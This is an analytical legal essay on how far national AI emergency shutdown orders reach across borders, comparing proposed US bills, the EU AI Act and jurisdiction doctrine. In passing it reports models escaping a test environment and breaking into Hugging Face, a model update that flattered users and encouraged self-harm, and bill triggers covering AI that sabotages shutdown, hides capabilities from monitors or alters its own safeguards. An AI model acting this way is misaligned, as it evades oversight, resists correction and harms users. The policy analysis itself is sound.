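# How far a national AI emergency order reaches: copied model weights, computing capacity abroad and foreign subsidiaries

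## What an emergency order does, and where its reach can end

An artificial intelligence (AI) emergency order is a binding government instruction, given at short notice, to restrict, suspend or shut down an AI model or the machines it runs on. Governments have held comparable powers over trains, aircraft and chemical plants for decades, but have only recently begun to apply such powers to AI. In June 2026 the United States applied an export-control power to two Anthropic models, and in July members of Congress introduced a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act, according to *The Law of Stop* by the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026).

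A national AI emergency order binds the people and companies that the issuing state can compel. An inspector can check a grounded aircraft because it is in one place, but copies of an AI model may be on machines in several countries at once, under several owners, and the government may not know about every copy. The order's effect depends on what the model is, who holds it and where it runs.

### Weights, training and compute

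Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are layers of small processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number for its strength, and these numbers are the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that during training, algorithms adjust the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples. The finished weights and the software that runs them make up the working model. Anyone with access to the weights can copy them like any other file, and the copy works as well as the original.

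AI models are trained in two stages. The first, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In the second stage, called post-training or fine-tuning, developers adjust the model for particular uses, which takes much less computing. Running the trained model is called inference. A computer passes a user's question through the finished weights and produces an answer. Training and inference both need compute, meaning chips and data centres.

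Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay to run the model, which can be expensive. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes a scenario in which the computing used for training levels off while the computing needed for each use grows a hundredfold. A thief running the stolen model at the scale of today's leading services would then spend far more on running it than its developer had spent on training it. That expense is a barrier to a rival mass service, but much less of one to a small group that wants a few thousand answers.

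### Hosted and open-weight models

A developer can offer a hosted model, keeping the weights on machines it controls and letting people use the model over the internet through an app or an interface for other software (an API). Or it can release an open-weight model, publishing the weights for anyone to download and run. The *International AI Safety Report* grades access in seven steps, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, code and training data are all public. For an emergency order, the most important distinction on that scale is whether the weights have left the developer's machines.

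*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between hosted and open-weight models with two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded over 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If OpenAI stopped offering that model, existing copies would still work.

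*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. It can do none of this with a downloaded copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that after the download there is no central point from which to watch what people do with the model. A government may therefore be unable to find out how many copies exist. Researchers are working on fingerprints, signals inside a model that would let an investigator trace a modified version back to its source, but these are harder to sustain once the weights are public.

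Sharing sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down. The *International AI Safety Report* considers this a real barrier to casual misuse, but someone who saved a copy can upload it elsewhere.

This also applies to recent, capable models. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The weights of a hosted model can also be stolen or leaked, although as of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of such a theft.

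### The chain from power to effect

An emergency order works only if four conditions are met. The government must have the legal power to issue it. The order must name an addressee, a person or company that the state can actually compel. The addressee must be able to do something that bears on the model, such as closing accounts, stopping servers or withholding updates. And that act must produce the effect the government wants.

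The party with the legal authority to halt a system can easily lack the technical means, and vice versa. This mismatch is Perez's central theme. He had two language models code some 1,400 incidents of harm from the public AI Incident Database and kept 1,213 of them. In roughly 80 per cent, he found that nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, the obstacle varied with the kind of harm. For deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, it was mostly that nobody had clear legal authority to intervene. For physical harm and systems that act on their own, it was mostly a lack of technical capacity. Because language models did the coding, I would not rely on the exact proportions, but the split is plausible. It matters here because a new statute can fix only the lack of legal authority.

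Tarn is an invented company with its headquarters in country A, where it hosts a model on its own servers. At noon the government of A orders Tarn to suspend the model. Tarn closes the accounts and stops the servers, and by evening nobody anywhere can use the model. All four links hold in this case. The next cases change one fact at a time.

Suppose that a year earlier Tarn gave a copy of the weights to a university in country B. Tarn obeys the order in full, but the university's copy keeps running, and Tarn cannot recall it. The act the order requires then fails to produce the intended effect, even though Tarn is entirely willing to comply.

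Suppose instead that there is no second copy, but Tarn's servers are in a rented data centre in B. If Tarn's engineers control the machines, they can shut them down from A, and the border hardly matters. But if Tarn refuses, or has lost control of the machines, only the owner of the data centre can shut them down, and A cannot compel that owner.

Or suppose a subsidiary runs the service in B. A subsidiary is a legally separate company, often formed under another state's law, that a parent company owns or controls. A can order the parent to instruct its subsidiary to stop. But the subsidiary's directors must follow B's law, and if B tells them to keep the service running, they face conflicting demands from two governments.

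Real deployments mix these cases. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point notes in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that AI now runs on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, so "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down."

### Making a rule and making people obey it

In the cases of the data centre and the subsidiary, the trouble lies in a distinction that international lawyers draw between two kinds of authority. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority to make its law apply to certain people, things or conduct. Jurisdiction to enforce is its authority to compel compliance or punish disobedience. (Lawyers add a third, jurisdiction to adjudicate, which concerns the reach of courts.)

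The United States, for example, taxes its citizens even when they live abroad, so an American in Lisbon may owe money to Washington. This is prescribing, which a country can easily do across borders. But an American tax officer cannot walk into a bank in Lisbon and take the money. If the same person owns a house in Ohio, the government can move to seize it for the unpaid tax.

The rules behind this example are fairly settled. *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* says customary international law requires a "genuine connection" between a state and what it wants to regulate, and nationality is one such connection. A state's power to enforce its rules is mostly limited to its own territory. According to the American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), the United States may not seize property abroad to satisfy an American judgment, even if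 it had the right to make the underlying rule, and one state's police may investigate or arrest people in another state only with that state's consent.

So A may well have the authority to write a rule that covers Tarn's servers in B and still have no right to send anyone to switch them off. But it can press Tarn to comply by fining it, seizing its assets in A or prosecuting its managers there. A company with most of its money and staff in A will usually give way, but the university in B has no reason to, because it has nothing in A to lose.

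The connection between a state and a company is harder to establish when the company is a foreign subsidiary. The United States sometimes treats a company as its own national because it was formed under US law, sometimes because its principal place of business is in the United States, and sometimes on both grounds. A subsidiary formed and run in B may meet neither test, in which case A needs another ground for its rule.

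### Three aims of an order

A government may want an emergency order to stop a running system, keep a model from spreading, or halt further training. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) similarly distinguishes restrictions on training, post-training and inference, and treats limiting proliferation as a separate task. A gap in an order's reach may defeat one of these aims but have little effect on another.

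If the aim is to stop a running system, time is short and control of that system matters most. Suppose that Tarn's model is helping someone break into hospital networks. An unused copy on a disk in B does no damage that afternoon, but a copy running on a foreign server that nobody in A can reach may do a great deal. Stopping the model may also not be enough when it works as an agent, meaning that software lets it act through accounts, browsers and other tools. Perez notes that the developer, the business that deploys the system and the infrastructure operator each hold part of the control over it, so a halt at one point can leave activity running at another. Instructions that the agent has already sent will still take effect. But the software around a model is conventional, and someone can stop it by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection.

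For an order against spread, even an unused copy matters, because it can be used to make any number of others. An order that arrives the day before Tarn publishes its weights can succeed completely, while the same order a day later can do little more than slow the copying. The measures that Barnett and colleagues propose against proliferation, such as better security for weights and limits on open release, therefore mostly have to be in place beforehand. Transferring the weights to a foreign subsidiary matters even if the subsidiary never serves a customer, because the transfer puts a copy under another state's law. A model's capabilities can also spread while its weights stay on the developer's servers. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one, and some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Closing accounts can therefore help limit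 spread even when the weights have never moved.

The largest training runs need a great many working chips, so foreign compute is the main gap in an order to stop them. The university in B can fine-tune its copy of the model and strip out the safeguards with a fraction of the equipment, though the weights alone do not let it build a more powerful successor from scratch. An order to stop "training" that is aimed only at giant data centres will miss this fine-tuning. Barnett and colleagues also observe that if the dangerous model already exists, restrictions on training lose much of their point and the government has to turn to restricting inference.

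### When the reach is too wide

An order can also have effects that the issuing state has no claim to impose. When Tarn stopped its servers in A, it cut off its users in every other country. A compelled only one company, within its own territory, but the effect reached everywhere the service did. A may have wanted to cut off only certain users, but if Tarn cannot tell at short notice who and where its users are, it can comply in time only by cutting off everyone.

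The people who lose the service may depend on it. In the same ITPro article, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that a sudden withdrawal could disrupt business workflows overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects smaller companies to suffer most, because they have less money to spread across several models. These are the opinions of people who sell security products, and neither offers a measurement. Abrupt shutdowns are also a known danger in older industries. In a chemical plant, one can cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent, so American workplace-safety law provides for a halt in "a safe and orderly manner".

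An order can be too wide and too narrow at once. A hospital in B that relies on Tarn's hosted service loses it by evening because of a decision by a government its patients did not elect, while the university across the street keeps running its own copy of the model.

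## The emergency powers that exist or are proposed

As of early December 2026, the United States has no statute written for stopping an AI model. When the government acted against two Anthropic models in June, it relied on export controls, the licensing rules for sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. Several bills would create a dedicated power, but they differ in who decides, how much must go wrong first and whom the order binds. The European Union already has a power it could use, though lawmakers designed it for policing a market. Most of these texts give little or no guidance on machines and companies outside the issuing state.

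### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) would require large AI companies to keep a working way to stop their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the department's cyber-defence arm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company itself would carry out the order, as Anadolu Agency points out, and the department would get no direct access to its servers.

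Two financial tests largely determine which companies the bill covers. The computing used to develop the system must be worth more than $100 million at US market prices for cloud computing. The company and its affiliates must also have had combined revenue of at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year.

The first test measures a quantity of computing by its price, so the bill's coverage changes as the price does. If an hour on one AI chip rents for $2, then $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, and the bill covers a model that took 60 million to develop. If the price drops to $1, the bill no longer covers that model, though the model is just as dangerous. The bill leaves the calculation to the Secretary but doesn't specify which date's price to use. The Secretary must update the definitions every year and could correct this then.

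An order requires a "covered incident", which the Secretary must determine has already occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
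- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by altering its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

The power is broad in that only the second kind requires any injury or loss. But it is also backward-looking, since evidence that a model could do one of these things does not by itself permit an order. A human thief who copies the weights does not set off any of the four triggers, because the bill mentions access to weights only where the system obtains them itself. To use this power against the spread of a stolen model, a government would have to wait until the copy set off one of the triggers, and would then need someone to address the order to.

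In writing the rules for companies, the Secretary must consider requiring them to be able to take graduated measures, such as slowing a system down, cutting its computing, disabling a single capability, suspending it, shutting it down, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. An order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The actions the bill names for orders are stopping inference, ending or suspending access, and shutting down, all of which apply to a running system. The list does not include training, but it is open-ended. The company must preserve the weights and operating records so that the model can be restored.

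A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and no answer counts as a refusal. The company can also appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no date on which an order expires.

A company that defies an order can be fined up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, 25 days of maximum fines would equal a year's revenue from the model. But the department can impose the fine only after notice and a hearing, so the fine can deter a company but can't stop a model immediately. Companies also have 15 days to report a covered incident after they learn of it, which is a long time if the government relies on them for warning.

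### Published weights, internal models and foreign developers

The bill covers a company only if it makes the system available to others "through a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". Someone who downloads a file of weights uses neither an interface nor a hosted service. A court could read "other similar mechanism" to include a download, but the phrase more naturally means something like the two mechanisms before it. A developer that gives its weights away may also earn too little from the model to meet the revenue test. If a company both hosts a model and publishes its weights, an order can stop the hosted service but not other people's copies, because the duties apply only to the company's own operations. The bill exempts anyone who uses or offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes, so even an American university running a downloaded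 copy for research would be exempt.

The Secretary could narrow some of these gaps by rule. One factor for updating the definitions is how companies make model weights available, which the department could cite either to cover open-weight developers or to exclude them.

It is less clear whether the bill covers models that a company uses only internally, and the incident that prompted the bill involved one. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced it, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives two reasons why the bill might not have applied. The breach began during a test, and the bill excludes events in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The breach also involved a model that OpenAI had not released, while the bill is aimed at systems offered to third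 parties.

Both obstacles are open to dispute. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and a model that is inside another company's servers has left any such environment. However, the bill does not define "other structured testing", which might cover the whole episode. The second obstacle is disputable because the bill defines a covered technology by computing alone and mentions availability to third parties only in its definition of a covered company. On one reading, a company that qualifies because of its public product could therefore face an order about a model it keeps to itself. The narrower reading seems more likely, because the definition of the company refers throughout to "such technology". On either reading, the bill does not cover a company with no public product.

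The definition of a covered company can include foreign developers. It contains no test of nationality, place of incorporation or server location, and the $500 million need not come from American customers. The reference to American cloud prices is a way to measure the amount of computing, wherever the training took place. But the only provision on action abroad concerns investigations, which the department may conduct "consistent with applicable law, outside the United States". The power to issue orders has no matching phrase. American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, and a company abroad could cite this difference to argue that Congress did not intend orders to apply outside the country.

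The same uncertainty affects subsidiaries. The bill counts affiliates' revenue towards the $500 million threshold, but it does not make an order against a parent binding on its affiliates. If Tarn's subsidiary in country B runs the service there, it might count as a covered company in its own right, because it operates the model and its parent's revenue would be added to its own. The government of A could then formally address an order to the subsidiary, but the subsidiary's staff and servers would be in B.

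### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model before it causes any harm. The Secretary would first have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must arise from the model doing one of three things: helping someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or committing what would be a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

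The only threshold for receiving an order is the amount of computing used in training. Any company in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) can receive one, so a well-funded laboratory with no sales could too. The bill also has revenue and spending thresholds, but according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), those determine who has further duties such as annual audits and independent verification.

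An order can cover development, deployment or internal use. It can therefore apply to unreleased models and to training, the latter of which the Kill Switch Act does not name. The Secretary can also limit an order to certain users, purposes or channels of access. "Deployment" includes making a model available for copying and modification, so the Secretary could stop a company from publishing its weights.

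The provisions on other people and other models go further than anything in the Kill Switch Act. An order binds the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, it extends to modified versions of the model, whether fine-tuned, compressed or merged. It also extends to new models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs after the developer receives the order, which would include many cases of distillation.

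But an order can stop a model only if it binds a person. The university in B received Tarn's weights a year ago and has since fine-tuned them, so its version is a modified model of the kind the order describes. But the university is not an affiliate of Tarn, and if it works independently, it does not act in concert with Tarn either. The order then covers the model but does not bind anyone who holds it, and this would be true even if the university were in Ohio.

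The rule on affiliates also appears to contain a drafting error. Its definition describes control "through an intermediary" but omits the usual words about direct control. Read literally, it covers a subsidiary of a subsidiary but not one that the parent owns directly. A court might well correct this, and a subsidiary that knowingly helps its parent evade an order would be bound anyway.

The bill refers repeatedly to "interstate or foreign commerce", wording that fits a foreign company serving American customers. Its section on emergency orders has no provision on servers abroad or on conflicts with another country's law. Courts would have to decide whether a general reference to foreign commerce overcomes the presumption against applying statutes abroad.

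The time limits are much tighter than in the Kill Switch Act. The Secretary can begin with a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without warning if the danger is too close to allow it. The provisional order lapses within 45 days. The company can demand a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order with adequate evidence. A final order requires written findings and lapses after 90 days, though the Secretary can renew it on fresh findings. The federal trial court in Washington reviews final orders. Before a final order, courts can hear only constitutional claims, so a company could lose the use of its model for about six weeks before any ordinary judicial review. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators risk ten years in prison.

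The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A repeat of the June action would be unenforceable if such a risk were a substantial part of the reason for it. An administration that relied on espionage or foreign access instead could still try export controls. The two House bills would conflict if Congress passed both unchanged. A Homeland Security order based on imminent catastrophic risk would be valid only if the Kill Switch Act expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders, and it does not.

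Trahan released a revised summary of the bill on 19 November 2026. The original bill would bar states from adding obligations for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The revision would let stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Politico reported further changes, including audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and said that Trahan might proceed without Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Trahan had not published the revised bill itself by the end of November, so the July version is still the only full text of the emergency power.

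### Anthropic's draft, a proposed ban and two outlines

Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act would let the Department of Commerce ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which draws on Politico's reporting. No other department or official could suspend one. The draft uses the same threshold of harm as the FRONTIER Act, which is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. It covers harm from biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control, but omits chemical and nuclear weapons, which the FRONTIER Act includes. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours.

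According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the policy framework behind the draft covers developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The research budget test would cover a company with no product to sell. Press accounts of the draft mention no rule on foreign conduct. Requiring a court order helps guard against misuse but slows the government, which must persuade a judge before the model is stopped. The FRONTIER Act allows review only after the model has stopped.

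The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 3 September, is a standing prohibition with no emergency trigger. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would outlaw systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution and loss of charter. American authorities can revoke an American charter, but the charter of a company formed abroad comes from another state. The sponsors seem aware of the problem of other countries, because the summary commits the United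 States to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere.

Two proposals from November are at an earlier stage. One is an outline of a SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The outline has no legal force, and the reach of any power in it will depend on definitions that a bill has yet to supply.

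California issued recommendations the day before. They call for baseline standards set by the state and would allow emergency shutdowns, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article on a risk-management website. A California shutdown power could have effects outside the state, because Anthropic and OpenAI are both headquartered in San Francisco and could hardly ignore an order from their home state. On its face, even the original FRONTIER Act would leave room for such a power, because its limits on state law concern disclosure, audits and incident reports, and its rule against other stop orders applies to federal officials.

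### Powers outside the United States

Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies the Act to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the provider is established. The Act also covers providers and deployers outside the Union if people in the Union use the output of their AI systems. Of the instruments compared here, the Act has the clearest rule about foreign companies.

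Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a provider of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, a provider that fails to comply with such a request faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

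Suppose Tarn serves Europeans from machines in country A. The Commission can require Tarn to take the model off the European market, and the fine gives Tarn a reason to obey even though the machines are elsewhere. The Commission has no comparable power over what Tarn offers customers in Brazil. A demand for better safeguards may affect more countries than a withdrawal, since Tarn may find it simpler to run one improved version everywhere than a separate one for Europe. Either way, the model keeps running in A. Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, which leaves much of a laboratory's work outside its scope. The procedure can also be slow, because the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it requests a measure, and an order against systemic risk depends on a prior evaluation.

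China proposed tighter export controls on AI in the autumn of 2026, The News International reported. Export controls can keep model weights or technical knowledge from leaving a country, but they do not stop a model already running inside it. Article 44 of China's existing Export Control Law, from 2020, provides for holding organisations and individuals outside China liable for violations that endanger its national security and interests.

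The United Kingdom's general emergency statute is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It allows regulations that prohibit specified activities and lapse within 30 days. Parliament wrote the Act with events such as floods and terrorist attacks in mind, and it has no special provision for AI models.

### The powers side by side

The table leaves out the SAFE AI Act outline and California's recommendations, which have no operative wording to compare.

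| Power and status in early December 2026 | Who decides, and on what trigger | Addressee | Penalty and review | Conduct abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917); in House committee | Secretary of Homeland Security; a covered incident has occurred | Company offering a system with over $100 million of computing behind it and $500 million in yearly revenue | Up to $20 million a day; reconsideration request within 48 hours, appeals court within 60 days | Investigations only |
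| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925); in House committees, under revision | Secretary of Commerce; imminent catastrophic risk | Developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations, its affiliates and those acting in concert | Up to $10 million a day, prison for wilful violations; hearing, then trial court | Refers to "foreign commerce"; no rule on foreign servers |
| Anthropic's AEGIS Act; private draft | Federal judge, at the request of Commerce; imminent risk from three listed sources | Largest developers | Judge decides before the model stops | No rule reported |
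| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act; introduced | Congress, by standing ban; new agency enforces it | Any person or entity | Dissolution of the company, up to 20 years in prison | Seeks international agreements and export controls |
| EU AI Act, Articles 93 and 101; in force | European Commission; breach of duties or serious systemic risk | Provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million; Court of Justice | Covers foreign providers that enter the EU market |

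Any American bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 must start again. Lieu told Bloomberg Government in November that Congress could pass the Kill Switch Act before then. He has since won a leadership post among House Democrats. Democrats will control both the House and the Senate from January, but a bill will still need a Republican president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. This makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

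### Are such powers wise?

Lieu argues that AI has moved from answering questions to taking actions, such as moving money or attacking networks, while the law gives the government no clear authority or procedure for stopping a system that goes wrong. Moran adds that development should continue as long as people can still control what they build. Their bill has support from groups that campaign on AI risk, including ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. Sanders trusts the companies less. His office points out that several have said they would pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and argues that none has taken meaningful steps to back this up.

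Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find it "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what would be shut down and when that would be justified. The bills support much of this finding. They give the decision to three different authorities: Homeland Security, Commerce and a judge. The loss-of-control trigger in the Kill Switch Act has no minimum level of harm, so read literally, it could cover almost any unintended goal outside a test, and only the proportionality requirement would prevent a shutdown over a minor malfunction. The FRONTIER Act sets a much higher threshold, but officials would have to judge under pressure whether a disaster is imminent.

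CNA notes that the administration that suspended Anthropic's models for nearly three weeks in June had barred the company from the Pentagon in February. Whatever the merits of either decision, a government in open dispute with a company has a motive to declare an emergency involving it. Expiry dates, written findings and review by a judge all make that harder, and the Kill Switch Act has the fewest of these protections.

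Anthropic's answer also has a weakness, because the company drafted rules that it would have to follow. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded to early criticism by saying that the draft did not include everything the company wanted and that the company would revise the language on state law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz still objected to overriding state law in return for a federal standard he considers too weak.

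The disagreement about a ban is more basic. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that would let the government block unsafe models and might require a waiting period before a powerful model may help build its successor. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Casar replied that AI too powerful for people to control should be illegal. Amodei's worry about other states applies only to the extent that an American halt leaves them free to continue, so the case for a domestic pause depends heavily on what other governments do.

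The Bureau of AI article raises a more practical objection, questioning whether anyone has ever tested the shutdown procedure. The Kill Switch Act requires companies to maintain the capability and directs the department to publish voluntary standards. But it doesn't expressly require a drill, and the audit it prescribes comes after an emergency order, so the first full test could come during an actual emergency.

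## What the law lets a state order abroad

A legislature can write an emergency power as broadly as it likes, but other countries accept only some foreign claims to make rules for people and machines on their soil, and they accept almost no claims to enforce those rules there. American courts also presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless there is a clear sign that it reaches abroad.

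### Grounds for a rule about a machine abroad

Suppose a model is running in country B and the government of country A wants it to stop. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, lists the grounds on which a state may make rules: territory, nationality, effects at home and the protection of the state. Whether country A can rely on any of these grounds depends mainly on who is running the model.

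A state may regulate conduct that takes place wholly or in substantial part on its territory. If Tarn's engineers in A remotely operate rented servers in B, a substantial part of the conduct takes place in A, and A can order them to stop. The university in B runs its copy on its own machines with its own staff, so all the relevant conduct takes place in B. Tarn trained the model in A, and A could punish Tarn if it broke a rule by training the model or sending it abroad. But where the model was trained doesn't put the university's present use on A's territory.

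Nationality gives A jurisdiction over its citizens and companies wherever they are, so Tarn can't escape A's rules by renting servers elsewhere. This ground doesn't extend to a model, which is neither a person nor a company. If one of the university's researchers is a citizen of A, A may forbid her to work on the model, but her colleagues can carry on.

The effects ground, which covers conduct abroad that has a substantial effect at home, is more useful to A and more open to dispute. It easily covers a criminal group in B that uses the model to break into hospitals in A. An order is harder to justify before any harm has occurred, which is when a government would most like to act. The third Restatement includes conduct "intended to have" a substantial effect. The newer fourth Restatement, quoted in H2O's *Territorial Principle*, a page from an online casebook, refers only to conduct that "has"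 one. The university's conduct meets neither test, because it has done no harm and intends none. A could argue that a serious risk is itself an effect, because its hospitals have to spend money on defences now. That argument is reasonable for a model that has already helped attackers elsewhere, but without some such limit it would let any state regulate any capable model anywhere.

The last ground covers certain conduct by foreigners abroad that is "directed against the security of the state". Espionage and counterfeiting a country's currency are the usual examples. A could rely on this ground against a group in B that used the model to attack A's military networks. It fits poorly against a university doing chemistry research with a model that A considers too dangerous, because the research isn't directed against anyone. If the mere existence of a powerful model abroad were enough of a threat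 to national security to justify an order, B could also order A's models to stop.

B always has a ground for jurisdiction because the machines are on its territory. International law has no settled ranking of competing claims to jurisdiction, so A may order Tarn to stop the model while B orders it to keep the model running, and both governments can be within their rights.

According to *Extraterritoriality's Empire* (2024), few international lawyers dispute that states have broad authority to extend their laws abroad. The article argues that self-determination, the right of a people to govern itself, should limit this authority. This argument seems stronger against a shutdown order than against a law that forbids a company to bribe foreign officials, because the order takes a service away from people in B who had no say in the decision.

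### The *Lotus* and the limit on enforcement

On 2 August 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, and a Turkish steamer, the *Boz-Kourt*, collided on the high seas, killing eight Turkish sailors and passengers. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and prosecuted him together with the Turkish captain. France argued that only French courts could try Demons for what he had done aboard a French ship. The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice.

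*The Case of the S.S. Lotus* (1927) concerned Turkey's prosecution of a French ship's officer over a collision on the high seas. The judges of the Permanent Court of International Justice split evenly, and Turkey won on the president's casting vote. They held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a treaty or custom permits it. Within its own territory, however, a state has "a wide measure of discretion" to apply its laws and courts to people, property and acts abroad. France therefore had to find a rule that prohibited the prosecution, and it could not. The judges also reasoned that the collision had taken effect aboard a Turkish ship, which they treated like Turkish territory, so Turkey could regard the offence as committed at home.

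The permissive half of this ruling has lost support over time. In *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder*, one of the judges already objected to the idea that international law permits whatever it doesn't prohibit. States later reversed the result for ship collisions through treaties in 1952 and 1958, as Serdy (2026) points out in a post that nevertheless defends the judgment. He adds that the International Court of Justice has never squarely disowned the principle, although it was described in a later case as having reached its high-water mark. Most lawyers now apply the requirement of a genuine connection, which leaves states less freedom than the *Lotus* judges did.

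The rule against using power on another state's territory still stands, so A may not send its police into a data centre in B. The law is less settled on whether A's officials may hack into the servers and disable them remotely. France holds that a cyberattack on French systems breaches its sovereignty. The British government said in 2018 that it saw no such rule specific to cyberspace, beyond the general ban on intervening in another state's affairs. If A did disable servers on B's territory this way, B might well treat the operation as an attack.

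### Pressure on whoever is within reach

Turkey waited to arrest the officer of the *Lotus* until he was in a Turkish port, rather than sending police to board the ship on the high seas. Most enforcement of rules about foreign conduct still works in much the same way. Suppose a company formed in B hosts a model there and has a sales office in A. Besides penalising the office, the government of A can forbid customers in A to buy from the company and suppliers in A to sell it chips, software or repairs. These bans work even if the company has no office, money or staff in A.

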